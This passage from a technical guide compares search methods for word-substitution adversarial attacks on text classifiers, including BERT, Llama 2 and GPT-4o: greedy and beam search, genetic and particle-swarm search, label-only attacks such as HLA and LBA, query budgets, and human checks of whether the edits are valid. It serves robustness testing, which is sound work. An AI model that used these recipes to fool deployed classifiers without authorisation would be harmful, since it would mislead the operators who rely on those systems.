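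Yoo and colleagues let the random search continue until it had tried every word, and the difference was much smaller. Ranking by deletion and random order had success rates within five percentage points of each other in 12 of 15 tests. In the other three, ranking's success rate was 7 to 20 points higher. On the Yelp reviews for which every search method flipped the prediction, ranking by deletion changed 5% to 9% of the words on average, depending on the search space, while random order changed 7% to 11%.

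The PWWS experiments support the same conclusion. The table shows results for a convolutional network, an older type of classifier, on long film reviews. All three searches used the best available substitute for each word.

| Order of changes | Accuracy after the attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading order | 10.0% | 15.1% |
| Saliency alone | 9.6% | 14.4% |
| PWWS score | 5.5% | 3.8% |

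Changing words in order from the beginning of the review to the end worked almost as well as ranking them by saliency. Ranking words by the PWWS score lowered accuracy further, but it had a larger effect on the number of changed words, which fell by almost three quarters.

Trying words in a good order therefore mainly reduces the number of edits. A search with no limit on edits will often reach the useful words eventually, but it will also change many others. These extra edits matter most when diagnosing a failure.

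### Beam search

In each round, a full greedy search scores every substitute for every unchanged word, without ranking the words first, and keeps the best text. Beam search does the same but keeps the best b texts, where b is the beam width, and then tries further changes to each. A greedy search is a beam search with a width of 1, and TextAttack uses a default width of 8.

The wider search helps when the best first change is not part of the best pair. On its own, "slow" gives a probability of 0.58 for "negative", and "dreary" gives 0.61. Suppose that "slow" and "feeble" together had left the probability at 0.52, but "dreary" and "feeble" had lowered it to 0.46. A greedy search would keep "slow" and discard "dreary", so it would miss the second pair. A beam search with a width of 2 would keep both words and find the flip in the second round.

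The extra choices require more queries. On the original version of the example, a full greedy search would use 1 + 12 + 9 = 22 queries to reach the flip, because it scores twelve single changes and then nine ways of adding a second. A beam of width 2 would use 31.

The difference in the number of queries grows quickly with the length of the text. With W editable words and T substitutes for each, a search with word ranking sends at most 1 + W + WT queries. A full greedy search can send up to 1 + T × W(W + 1)/2, and a beam search of width b can send up to about b times as many as that. For 100 editable words with eight substitutes each, the limits are 901 queries with ranking and 40,401 for the full greedy search. Most successful searches stop long before they reach these limits.

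### The genetic algorithm

Alzantot and colleagues use a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of edited texts and combines them. Combining two texts that each contain a useful change can produce one that contains both changes.

The algorithm makes individual edits with a routine called Perturb. Given a text and a target label, Perturb does the following:

1. It picks a word at random, favouring words that have many close neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors. It never picks common articles and prepositions.
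2. It finds the word's eight nearest neighbours, applies the distance limit, and keeps the four that the language model ranks highest.
3. It sends a version of the text with each of these substitutes to the model under test, and returns the version with the highest probability for the target label.

Perturb chooses which word to replace at random, but it always replaces a given word in a given text with the same substitute.

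The full search then runs as follows:

1. **Initial population.** Apply Perturb to the original text 60 times, giving 60 texts with one change each.
2. **Fitness.** Measure the fitness of each text, which is the probability that the model assigns to the target label.
3. **Stopping.** If the model gives the fittest text the target label, return that text. If the search has reached its limit of 20 generations, give up.
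4. **Keeping the best member.** Copy the fittest text into the next generation unchanged, so that the highest fitness can never fall.
5. **Selection.** For each of the other 59 places, draw two parents at random, with probabilities proportional to their fitness.
6. **Crossover.** Build a child by taking the word at each position from one parent or the other, with equal probability.
7. **Mutation.** Apply Perturb to the child, add the result to the new generation, and return to step 2 when all the places are full.

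The target label matters when there are more than two labels. In the runner example, the target was "contradiction", so a flip to "neutral" would not have ended the search.

With these settings, a search that runs to its limit can use nearly 5,000 queries, because each call to Perturb can use four queries. Results can vary between runs because the choice of words, parents and crossover is random, so a tester should record the random seed and repeat failed runs. The greedy and beam searches give the same result each time if the model always gives the same output for the same input.

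### The same review in the genetic search

For the review "A dull plot with a weak ending", the target label is "positive". Suppose that the population has only three members:

| Member | Fitness: P(positive) | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| A slow plot with a weak ending | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| A dull plot with a feeble ending | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| A dull story with a weak ending | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The fitness values add up to 0.72, so the first member's chance of selection in each draw is 0.42/0.72 = 0.58. The weaker members still have a reasonable chance, which matters because the second member contains the word that the first one needs.

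If the first two members become parents, the child is equally likely to take "slow" or "dull", and equally likely to take "feeble" or "weak". It therefore has a one in four chance each of getting both edits, only "slow", only "feeble", or neither, which leaves the original review. A child with both edits has a fitness of 0.53, which is enough to flip the answer.

However, the algorithm mutates the child before checking it. If Perturb picks "plot", the result could be "A slow story with a feeble ending", which also flips the answer but includes a change that wasn't needed to flip it.

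Mutation can also produce a child with both edits. The first two members are drawn as parents with probability 2 × 0.58 × 0.25 = 0.29, so crossover alone puts both edits into about 7% of all children. About half of the children have "slow" but not "feeble". If Perturb is equally likely to pick each of the four words, it will add "feeble" to a quarter of these, or 13% of all children. Mutation is therefore more likely than crossover to complete the pair in such a short text. In a long review that needs ten or more edits, crossover becomes more useful because it can combine several edits at once, whereas mutation makes one change at a time.

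A population of 60 would be wasteful here. Perturb always picks the same substitute for a given word in the original review, so the initial population could contain at most four different texts.

Alzantot's group let a search change at most 20% of the words in a review. Neither search could have returned this example under that limit, because it changes two words out of seven, or 29%.

### Results of the genetic algorithm

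Alzantot's group tested the algorithm in 2018 on IMDB film reviews and on sentence pairs from SNLI, the caption-based dataset that Bowman's group built. They attacked only inputs that the classifiers had labelled correctly, and used at most 100 words of each review.

| | IMDB film reviews | SNLI sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs attacked | 1,000 | 500 |
| Limit on changed words | 20% | 25% |
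| Success rate, genetic algorithm | 97% | 70% |
| Average share of words changed | 14.7% | 23% |
| Success rate, greedy baseline | 52% | Not tested |
| Average share of words changed, greedy baseline | 19% | Not tested |

The greedy baseline applied Perturb repeatedly to a single text, with no population or crossover. On the film reviews, it succeeded about half as often as the genetic algorithm and changed more words. The group did not report baseline results for sentence pairs because the baseline never succeeded within the limit on changes.

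This comparison shows that a population helps when the search picks words at random, but not that the genetic algorithm is better than TextFooler or PWWS, which choose words much more carefully than the baseline. In later tests with identical search spaces, Yoo and colleagues found that the genetic algorithm usually did no better than beam search.

The 97% success rate also depends on fairly heavy editing. Changing 14.7% of the words means changing about 15 words in a 100-word review. Most volunteers still gave the edited reviews their original labels, but texts with so many changes make poor diagnostic examples.

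### Variants of the genetic algorithm

TextAttack's version keeps the general method but selects parents with a softmax instead of simple proportions. At TextAttack's default temperature of 0.3, a standard softmax would give the three members in the example chances of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, which are slightly more even than the simple proportions. TextAttack also checks whether each child passes the constraints, because two acceptable edits may break a constraint when combined. If 20 retries fail, it uses one of the parents instead.

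Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, judge each text by the change in the classifier's probabilities, the overlap with the original words, and the similarity in meaning. One text beats another outright only if it is at least as good on all three measures. This favours texts with few changes throughout the search, instead of just rejecting those that exceed a limit. Their crossover cuts both parents at the same random point and swaps everything after it. In the invented review, if the cut fell anywhere between "dull" and "weak", one of the two children would get both useful edits.

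The search flipped the predictions of three LSTM classifiers on an average of 66% of short film reviews and 36% of long ones. For example, replacing "cumbersome" with "burdensome" in a description of a "cliche-ridden movie" made the classifier label the review positive. This is useful for diagnosis because the two words are close in meaning and both are critical.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes a more recent version with looser rules. The search chooses substitutes that fit the surrounding words, but sets no minimum similarity and doesn't check part of speech. It reduced a convolutional network's accuracy on short film reviews from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE reduced it to 27.6%. But it changed 21% of the words, compared with 13% for BAE.

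The outputs suggest that the looser rules account for part of this difference. In one review, the search turned a "powerful, naturally dramatic piece" of film-making into an "emphatic, naturally whopping piece". In news texts, it replaced "Melbourne" with other Australian cities, which fit the same contexts.

### Particle swarm search

Particle swarm search also uses a population, but it moves each text towards the best ones found so far instead of combining texts to make new ones. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) adapted it from a method for searching continuous spaces. Each particle's position is an edited text, and its velocity is a set of numbers, one for each word, that determine how likely each word is to change.

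The search records the best text each particle has reached and the best text any particle has reached. In each round, a particle may copy some words from its own best text and then some from the overall best. It may also receive a random new substitution. During the search, the chance of copying from its own best text falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while the chance of copying from the overall best rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The particles therefore explore separately at first and gather around the best text later.

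The search limits the number of edits by setting the probability of a random substitution to max(0, 1 − 2m), where m is the share of words that already differ from the original. If two of seven words have changed, the probability is 0.43. Once half have changed, random substitutions stop.

In the invented review, suppose a particle's own best text contains "feeble" and the overall best contains "slow". The particle can flip the prediction in a single round by copying "feeble" in the first step and "slow" in the second.

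With 60 particles, at most 20 rounds and substitutes from HowNet, the search flipped 98.7% of a BERT classifier's correct answers on film reviews and 78.9% on sentence pairs. When Zang's group ran the same search with WordNet, the success rates were 96.2% and 62.6%. HowNet supplied about 13 or 14 substitutes per word on these datasets, compared with three or four from WordNet. The extra substitutes made little difference on long reviews but helped considerably on short hypotheses, which have few other words to replace.

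### Removing edits that the flip does not need

Any of these searches can return a text with unnecessary changes. A greedy search may keep an early substitution that later ones make redundant, and the genetic algorithm adds a mutation to every child whether or not it needs one. A tester can remove most of these changes by restoring the original words one at a time, querying the model after each, and putting the edit back only if the answer becomes correct.

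Suppose the genetic search returned "A slow story with a feeble ending", with a probability of 0.46 for "negative". Restoring "plot" gives 0.47, so the prediction is still wrong and the change to "story" is unnecessary. With "plot" restored, also restoring "dull" gives 0.82, and restoring "weak" instead gives 0.58. Either one corrects the prediction, so this flip needs both remaining edits. This check would not find other pairs of edits that might also flip the prediction.

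A first pass takes one query per changed word, or about 15 for a typical edited review in the 2018 experiment. Restoring one word can make another edit unnecessary, so the tester should repeat the pass until it restores no more words.

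## Choosing a search for the access and query budget available

Search methods can only be ranked if they all search the same space. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler's greedy search with word ranking and Alzantot's genetic algorithm under the same constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often. Jin's group had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot's group had for the genetic algorithm, but TextFooler's constraints were looser.

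### A comparison with the space held constant

In 2020, Yoo and colleagues compared greedy search with word ranking, full greedy search, beam search, the genetic algorithm and particle swarm search. They ran each one in the three spaces built from counter-fitted vectors, HowNet and WordNet. The models were BERT and LSTM classifiers of Yelp reviews and one-sentence film reviews, plus a BERT classifier of sentence pairs. Each search therefore had 15 tests, with no limit on queries.

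The table shows how the number of queries grows for a text with W words and up to T substitutes per word. Here b is the beam width, p is the population size, and g is the number of rounds.

| Search | Queries grow in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Greedy with word ranking | W × T |
| Full greedy | W² × T |
| Beam | b × W² × T |
| Genetic algorithm | g × p × T |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T |

Doubling the length of a text roughly doubles the number of queries needed for word ranking but quadruples the number for full greedy and beam search. The genetic algorithm's maximum number of queries doesn't depend on length, because each mutation tries substitutes for only one word. For a text of W words with T substitutes per word, the formula for particle swarm with 60 members and 20 rounds gives 1,200 × W × T queries, compared with 8 × W² × T for a beam search of width 8. Particle swarm therefore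 needs more queries than this beam search on texts shorter than 150 words.

These are the results for BERT with WordNet substitutes:

| Search | Yelp reviews: success | Queries | Film reviews: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word ranking by deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Full greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam, width 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
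| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

Across the tests, particle swarm used about 6.3 times as many queries as beam search and succeeded only 1.2 percentage points more often. The query ratio excludes one extreme test, which would raise it to 10.8. Almost all of the extra success came from the long Yelp reviews, where particle swarm's average lead was 2.8 points. On the shorter texts, the lead was about 0.1 points, too small to justify the extra queries.

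The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 of the 15 tests and had a higher success rate in only one.

The query counts are averages over successful searches, so a tester who sets the budget at the average will cut off many searches that would have succeeded. A failed search often uses more queries, because it continues until no options remain.

Yoo's group also measured success at different budgets. On both kinds of review, word ranking succeeded more often when the budget was small, but full greedy and beam search overtook it at larger budgets. On sentence pairs, ranking often used more queries than it saved. For example, with counter-fitted vectors, ranking by deletion used 22 queries per success and full greedy search used seven. Most words had so few acceptable substitutes that trying them all took fewer queries than finding out which words mattered.

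The search most likely to succeed on a single text may find fewer errors over a whole test because it uses more queries per text. Suppose a tester can make 100,000 queries on Yelp reviews, and failed searches use about as many queries as successful ones. At the rates in the table, word ranking could attack about 420 reviews and flip about 228 answers, while beam search could attack about ten reviews and flip seven. Word ranking is therefore usually the better starting point for a tester who wants enough errors to see a pattern.

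The disadvantage of ranking words with an unknown-word marker is that it makes more edits. In the same search space, it changed an average of 9.0% of the words, while beam search changed 4.5%. Undoing unnecessary edits afterwards can reduce this difference with a few extra queries per text.

### Two meanings of "greedy search"

Yoo's group concluded that the genetic algorithm often does worse than simple greedy methods. Morris's group found the opposite in the same year, using the same software. On film reviews, with TextFooler's constraints, the genetic algorithm flipped 95.0% of a BERT classifier's correct answers using an average of 3,226 queries, while greedy search flipped 91.1% using an average of 77.

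The studies use "greedy" for different searches, so their results don't really conflict. The greedy search in Morris and colleagues' comparison is TextFooler's, which ranks the words once and then changes them in that order. The genetic algorithm also beat this kind of search in 14 of 15 tests in Yoo's benchmark. Full greedy search is stronger, because it reconsiders every unchanged word in each round. The genetic algorithm still beat it in all nine tests on short texts, but in only one of the six on Yelp reviews.

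The genetic algorithm finds somewhat more errors than word ranking, but it used around 40 times as many queries in Morris's test. A tester who can make that many queries on short texts should use beam search, which succeeds about as often as the genetic algorithm with fewer queries.

### When the search method hardly matters

If the constraints are very strict, there is little to search. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) examined the counter-fitted space from Yoo's benchmark, which requires a word similarity of at least 0.9. They found that a word has an average of only 0.72 acceptable substitutes before the other constraints remove some. Many words have none, and the rest average 2.63.

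A very simple search picks words and substitutes at random and keeps any change that lowers the correct label's score. Against BERT on film reviews, it succeeded 17.3% of the time with 15 queries, while beam search succeeded 21.8% of the time with 175. The random search had a small advantage because it could change the same word more than once, which the other searches could not.

With no constraints, almost every search succeeded. The random search flipped 98.7% of the answers with 16 queries, and beam search flipped all of them with about 2,500. But the random search changed 37.5% of the words, while beam search changed 8.9%.

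Success rates are therefore a poor way to compare searches when the search space is nearly empty or unconstrained. They are more informative between those extremes. In the WordNet results above, for example, beam search had a success rate 13 percentage points higher than word ranking on Yelp reviews.

### Making word ranking cheaper

Ranking whole sentences before words, as in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, can save queries on long texts. Against a DistilBERT classifier of long film reviews, it cut the average number of queries by about 15%, from 425 to 362, with almost the same success rate. The paper's headline saving of about 25% is relative to a different method, which used 484 queries.

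The sentence-based versions don't always save queries. Against a Llama 3 classifier on the same reviews, they used 6 to 29 more than ordinary ranking. For one-sentence reviews, a tester has to divide the text into groups of words rather than sentences, which reduced the average number of queries against DistilBERT from 50 to 38.

### Searching with labels alone

To cope with the lack of feedback under label-only access, the attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* works backwards. It first finds a heavily edited text that the model gets wrong, and then makes that text more like the original. Later papers call this attack HLA, among other names. It has three steps:

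1. Pick 30% of the word positions at random. Replace these words one at a time with random synonyms, and stop as soon as the label changes. The synonyms come from the 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours with the same part of speech.
2. Put back as many original words as possible while the model's answer stays wrong, starting with the words that most increase the similarity to the original text.
3. Run a genetic algorithm to find the most similar text that the model still gets wrong.

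Unlike the genetic algorithm in Alzantot's attack, the one in step 3 uses similarity to the original text as its fitness score. The tester can calculate this score without querying the model, and uses queries only to check whether each candidate is still misclassified.

Suppose the random changes turn the earlier invented review, "A dull plot with a weak ending", into "A dreary story with a feeble finale", which the classifier labels positive. This example ignores the 30% limit because the text is so short. Restoring "plot" and "ending" leaves the label positive, so the search keeps both original words. Restoring either "dull" or "weak" makes the label negative, so the search keeps "dreary" and "feeble". The third step may then replace "dreary" with "slow" if this makes the sentence more similar to the original and the label stays positive.

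Restoring original words reverses most of the changes made by the random start. For a BERT classifier of long film reviews, the random start changed 20.1% of the words. Restoring words reduced this to 6.0%, and adding the genetic algorithm reduced it to 3.1%. Without the restoring step, the genetic algorithm was at least five times slower.

The complete attack flipped 98.9% of BERT's correct answers on these reviews and 94.8% on sentence pairs. Zang's particle swarm search, which uses probabilities, had lower rates on both. These results don't show that labels are more useful than probabilities, because the two attacks drew substitutes from different sources and the label-only paper gives no query counts.

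Also, some of the flips were not errors. In one pair, the premise was that larger ski resorts were 90 minutes away. The attack changed "ski resorts" to "skating resorts" in the hypothesis, and the predicted label changed from entailment to neutral, which is correct for the edited pair.

### Label-only search with fewer queries

The genetic algorithm uses many queries because it checks a population of candidates in every round. It may also try every synonym for a word, which can take up to 50 queries. TextHoaxer (2022) and LeapAttack (2023) instead keep a single text and estimate which direction to move it in the word-vector space. These estimates are often inaccurate, which wastes some queries.

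*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) changes the second and third steps. When restoring words, it chooses the best next word again after each restoration, because each one changes how much the others would add to the similarity. This leaves fewer edits for the third step, which needs more queries.

To improve a remaining edit, the search tries a small random sample of synonyms. Among those that keep the text misclassified, it chooses the one that makes the text most similar to the original, which Liu and colleagues call the transition word. The search then compares the transition word with a few of its own synonyms, without querying the model, to find which direction in the vector space increases the similarity. Finally, it picks a synonym in that direction and checks that the model still misclassifies the text.

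Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, avoid querying many candidates at all. Their search changes one word at random and calculates a score for the new text:

π(x′) = A(x′) × Q(x′).

A is higher for positions where changes have often flipped the label earlier in the search. Q combines similarity to the original, the reduction in changed words, grammar and fluency. The search is more likely to accept a candidate if π(x′) is high compared with the score of the current text, and it queries the model only for candidates it accepts. It can return to a word it has already changed, whereas the earlier methods tend to choose a replacement for one word and then move to the next.

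Guo and colleagues compared the label-only searches on BERT with small budgets. All five began with the same kind of random start, so they had the same success rate. They differed in how many words they changed:

| Search | Short film reviews, 50 queries | Long film reviews, 400 queries |
|---|---|---|
| HLA | 31.0% | 22.9% |
| TextHoaxer | 21.6% | 14.1% |
| LeapAttack | 23.6% | 19.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 25.2% | 17.9% |
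| LBA | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Success rate of each search | 90.7% | 87.3% |

LBA needs fewer edits than the other attacks but does not flip more answers. Which attack does better also depends on the query budget. On short reviews, HQA-Attack changed more words than the older TextHoaxer with 50 queries, but slightly fewer with 100.

Even with access to the probabilities, TextFooler flipped only 13.7% of the answers on short reviews with 50 queries, compared with 73.2% with 150. It uses about 20 queries to rank the words and then changes them one by one, whereas the label-only searches change many words immediately. A tester with score access and a very small query budget may therefore do better by ignoring the scores at first.

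LBA also works on larger models. With 50 queries per short review, it flipped 89.6% of the correct answers from Llama 2, 96.6% from Vicuna and 71.7% from a GPT-4o model. With 200 queries per Yelp review, the rates were 63.1%, 74.7% and 50.7%. These searches assume that the model always gives the same label to the same text, but large language models don't always do this.

Many of the examples behind the high success rates are doubtful. Ten volunteers labelled texts that LBA had produced against BERT with its middle budget. They gave the original label to 90.6% of the long film reviews but only 70.4% of the short ones. For HLA, the figures were 64.4% and 62.8%.

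### Combining label-only searches

OASIS, from Chen and colleagues, runs HQA-Attack first, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. VIWHard uses a local model to identify important words, and TextHacker learns from which edits have flipped the label. Each search restarts from the original text and uses what remains of a shared budget of 1,000 queries. OASIS accepts a result only if it changes at most 10% of the words and has a similarity to the original of at least 0.9.

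The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5, a large language model, first with instructions alone and then after fine-tuning on each task. SST-2 contains short film reviews, AG News contains news items, and Yahoo contains questions and answers.

| | SST-2 | AG News | Yahoo | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only: OASIS | 48.7% | 60.4% | 51.5% | 40.1% |
| Instructions only: best single search | 47.2% | 53.6% | 49.4% | 38.3% |
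| Fine-tuned: OASIS | 42.0% | 41.2% | 56.5% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned: best single search | 37.5% | 40.4% | 55.8% | 61.3% |

The chain beats the best single search by only 0.7 to 6.8 percentage points. Its main benefit is that the tester doesn't need to know in advance which search will work best. LimeAttack was the best single search on the model given only instructions, and HQA-Attack was the best on the fine-tuned one.

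Combining the strongest searches isn't necessarily best, because they may succeed on the same texts. On Yahoo, a chain of the three searches that did best on the local model flipped 49.5% of the fine-tuned model's answers, while OASIS flipped 56.5%. The chain also did worse than HQA-Attack alone, which flipped 55.8%. This is odd because HQA-Attack runs first in the chain.

OASIS's success rates are mostly lower than LBA's, but this doesn't show that OASIS is a worse method, because LBA's test had no 10% limit on changed words. On short reviews, LBA's examples changed an average of 14% of the words, even against BERT.

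### A guide to choosing

The budgets in this table are approximate and are per text. They come from the experiments above, so a tester should try two or three searches on a small sample first.

| Access | Text | Queries per text | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores or labels | Any text with few allowed versions | Enough for all of them | Try every version |
| Scores | One or two sentences | Under 100 | Full greedy |
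| Scores | One or two sentences | Several hundred | Beam search, width 8 |
| Scores | Several sentences or more | A few hundred | Word ranking, perhaps by sentence first |
| Scores | Several sentences or more | Several thousand | Full greedy |
| Scores | Several sentences or more | Tens of thousands | Beam search or particle swarm |
| Labels only | One or two sentences | 50 to 150 | LBA |
| Labels only | Several sentences or more | 200 to 1,000 | LBA |
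| Labels only | Any | About 1,000, with a strict limit on edits | A chain such as OASIS |

With no queries to the target model, the only option is transfer, which means using adversarial examples found on another model. For diagnosis, it usually makes sense to run a search that needs few queries on many texts, and to run searches that need more queries only on the texts where the first search fails.

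### Why a failed search is not proof of robustness

A search can fail because no allowed edit changes the model's answer, or because it ran out of queries or looked in the wrong places. In OASIS's results on SST-2, HQA-Attack flipped 18.5% of Qwen2.5's correct answers when the model had only instructions and 37.5% after fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning made the model easier to fool. LimeAttack flipped 47.2% with only instructions and 22.9% after fine-tuning, which suggests the opposite. A tester who used only one of these searches would have reached a conclusion about fine-tuning that depended on which search they chose.

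The model's probabilities can also make a search fail. A classifier calculates a raw score lᵢ for each label and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(c | x) = exp(l_c / T) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ / T).

The temperature T is normally 1. Lowering it raises the probability of the most likely label but doesn't change which label that is, so the model makes the same errors.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, lowered the temperature of a film-review classifier until its average confidence was 99.98%. Its accuracy on unedited reviews stayed at 89.0%, but its accuracy rose from 17.8% to 54.4% under TextFooler's attack and from 20.4% to 59.3% under PWWS. Some training methods produce the same overconfidence by accident. The apparent robustness largely disappeared when Raina, Tan and colleagues corrected the confidence.

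Suppose one edit leaves the correct label's raw score 8 points ahead and another leaves it 6 points ahead. At a temperature of 1, the correct label's probabilities are 0.9997 and 0.9975, so the search can rank the second edit as better. At a temperature of 0.1, both probabilities are so close to 1 that a computer may round them to the same number, in which case the search fails because it cannot rank the edits.

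A tester who has the raw scores can choose a more useful temperature. If the model returns only probabilities and they are nearly all 0 or 1, a label-only search is a good second test because it doesn't use the probabilities.

When a text has too many allowed versions to try them all, a tester can estimate how common errors are by drawing versions at random, with equal probability. If 1,000 such versions produce no error, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all versions would produce one. But if the text has 12 quintillion versions, up to about 36 quadrillion of them could still produce errors.

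## Checking that the examples found are real errors

A search stops once the edited text passes the constraints and changes the model's answer. The new answer may be right, though, because the edit may have changed the correct answer too. In one example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler replaced "hardly memorable" with "just memorable" in a lukewarm film review, and a BERT classifier's label changed from negative to positive, which is arguably right. People need to read the texts to pick out such cases, and they often reject far more examples than you would expect from the automatic similarity scores.

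### Why a search collects bad edits

Even when most edits that pass the constraints keep the correct label, most of the examples a search returns can be false errors. Suppose that 1,000 edited versions of a text pass, but 100 of them should have been rejected because their correct label has changed. A good model will change its answer, or flip, on most of those 100, say 80. If it also wrongly flips on 2% of the 900 acceptable versions, that adds 18 flips, so only 18 of the 98 flips are real errors. For a better model that errs on 1% of the acceptable versions, only 9 of 89 flips are real errors. The more accurate the model is, the larger the share of its flips that come from bad edits.

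*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports signs of this in the words that four attacks removed and inserted. On news texts with four possible topics, 67% of the words that TextFooler removed were relatively most common in training texts with the correct label. Only 25% of the words it inserted were, the share expected by chance. For PWWS and BAE, the shares of inserted words were 16% and 9%, so their new words tended to point to a wrong topic. A classifier may rely too heavily on such associations, but a word that belongs to another topic can also be a good reason to change the label.

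Flaws in how a constraint works also inflate success rates. TextFooler's sentence check compares each new version of a text only with the previous one. When Hauser's group made it compare with the original text instead, at the same thresholds, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news texts and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews. The unmodified check had been stopping almost no attacks, since removing it raised the rates only to 89% and 91%.

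Tightening the constraints changes which mistakes the search finds. Chiang and Lee point out that the wrong verb forms in the stricter TextFooler's output reveal a weakness in its grammar checker as well as in the classifier.

### Three questions about an edited text

Reviewers can ask whether an edit keeps the correct label the same, whether it keeps the meaning the same, and whether the edited text looks natural. The three answers often differ for the same edit. The edits below all come from successful attacks on BERT, and the answers for them are judgement calls. The "Congress" edit is from Singh and colleagues, whose search also changed one other word in that text, and the rest are from Morris's group.

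| Edit | Same label? | Same meaning? | Natural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" | Yes | Nearly | Yes |
| "Congress" to "Senate" in a news item | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction" | Yes | Roughly | No |
| "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" | Doubtful | No | Yes |

The first question determines whether an example is valid and counts as an error. The second affects how the tester can describe the error, since a tester can't say that the model is sensitive to paraphrase if the meaning has changed. The third affects how important the error is, since users are unlikely to write about "gargantuan character interaction".

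### Two studies that seem to disagree

Twenty volunteers in 2018 labelled 100 film reviews that Alzantot and colleagues had altered with their genetic algorithm, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original label. Two years later, Morris's group showed judges reviews altered by the same attack, next to the originals, and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. The average answer was 2.70 on a scale from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree").

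Both results can be right, because one study measured whether the label changed and the other whether the meaning did. A long review usually expresses its opinion several times, so a search can replace 15% of the words and spoil several sentences while leaving the review clearly negative. Alzantot's volunteers also compared 100 edited reviews with their originals, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, near the scale's midpoint of 2.5, which fits well with the later result, although Alzantot's group took it to mean that the difference was small.

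*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), a larger study, asked the same people to label adversarial examples and to rate how well they preserved the original meaning. Participants gave 84.2% of the examples from a faster version of Alzantot's attack their original label, but rated the examples only 2.67 out of 4 for preserved meaning.

Alzantot's group gives no figure for unedited reviews to compare with the 92.3%, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 7.7% is due to the edits. The volunteers also saw only film reviews. Nobody checked the sentence pairs, such as the one in which "runner" became "racer", even though a single word is most likely to change the correct label in a pair.

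### The audit by Morris and colleagues

In 2019, Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label that people would give. They had used two human judges, according to Dyrmishi's survey of earlier work. Morris and colleagues tested the claim by having paid online workers rate 100 successful examples for each attack and dataset, with ten ratings per example. They counted the meaning as preserved if the average rating was at least 4, or "Agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28, between "Not sure" and "Agree".

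LanguageTool found more grammatical errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic algorithm's. Many were errors that people rarely make. In 3,115 examples, for instance, it found "a" before a plural word 294 times, compared with 20 in the originals. One such edit changed a critic's "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick". These counts are probably too low because LanguageTool misses many wrong verb forms.

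To test naturalness, the group mixed original and edited film-review sentences and asked judges which ones a computer had altered. The judges were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They mistook 43% of TextFooler's sentences for originals.

The group then looked for thresholds that matched people's judgements. Workers rated pairs of words at different levels of similarity, and the group used the ratings to set a minimum word similarity of 0.90, up from TextFooler's 0.5. Using that minimum, they generated examples at five levels of sentence similarity from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate 100 from each. On average, workers agreed that the examples at 0.98 preserved the meaning, so that became the minimum sentence similarity. TFAdjusted is TextFooler with these two thresholds and LanguageTool as a filter. The table shows its results against BERT classifiers, and how they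 change when each constraint is removed in turn. MNLI is an inference dataset with more varied texts than SNLI.

| | IMDB | Yelp | Short film reviews | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
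| Without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Without the sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Without the word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

The success rate on IMDB fell from 85.0% to 13.9%, and it fell by more on the other datasets. The word threshold accounts for most of the drop. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than TextFooler, even though every text still had a sentence similarity of at least 0.98. Even a very high sentence-similarity score is therefore poor evidence that an example is valid.

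TFAdjusted's examples also looked more natural, and judges could identify altered sentences only 58.8% of the time.

### Larger and stricter studies

Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 texts, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks. The texts were film and service reviews of up to 50 words, and the model under test was DistilBERT. Each participant first saw five altered texts mixed with five unrelated originals and answered questions about each text on its own. Later they compared other altered texts with their originals. The table shows six of the attacks.

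| | Original label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
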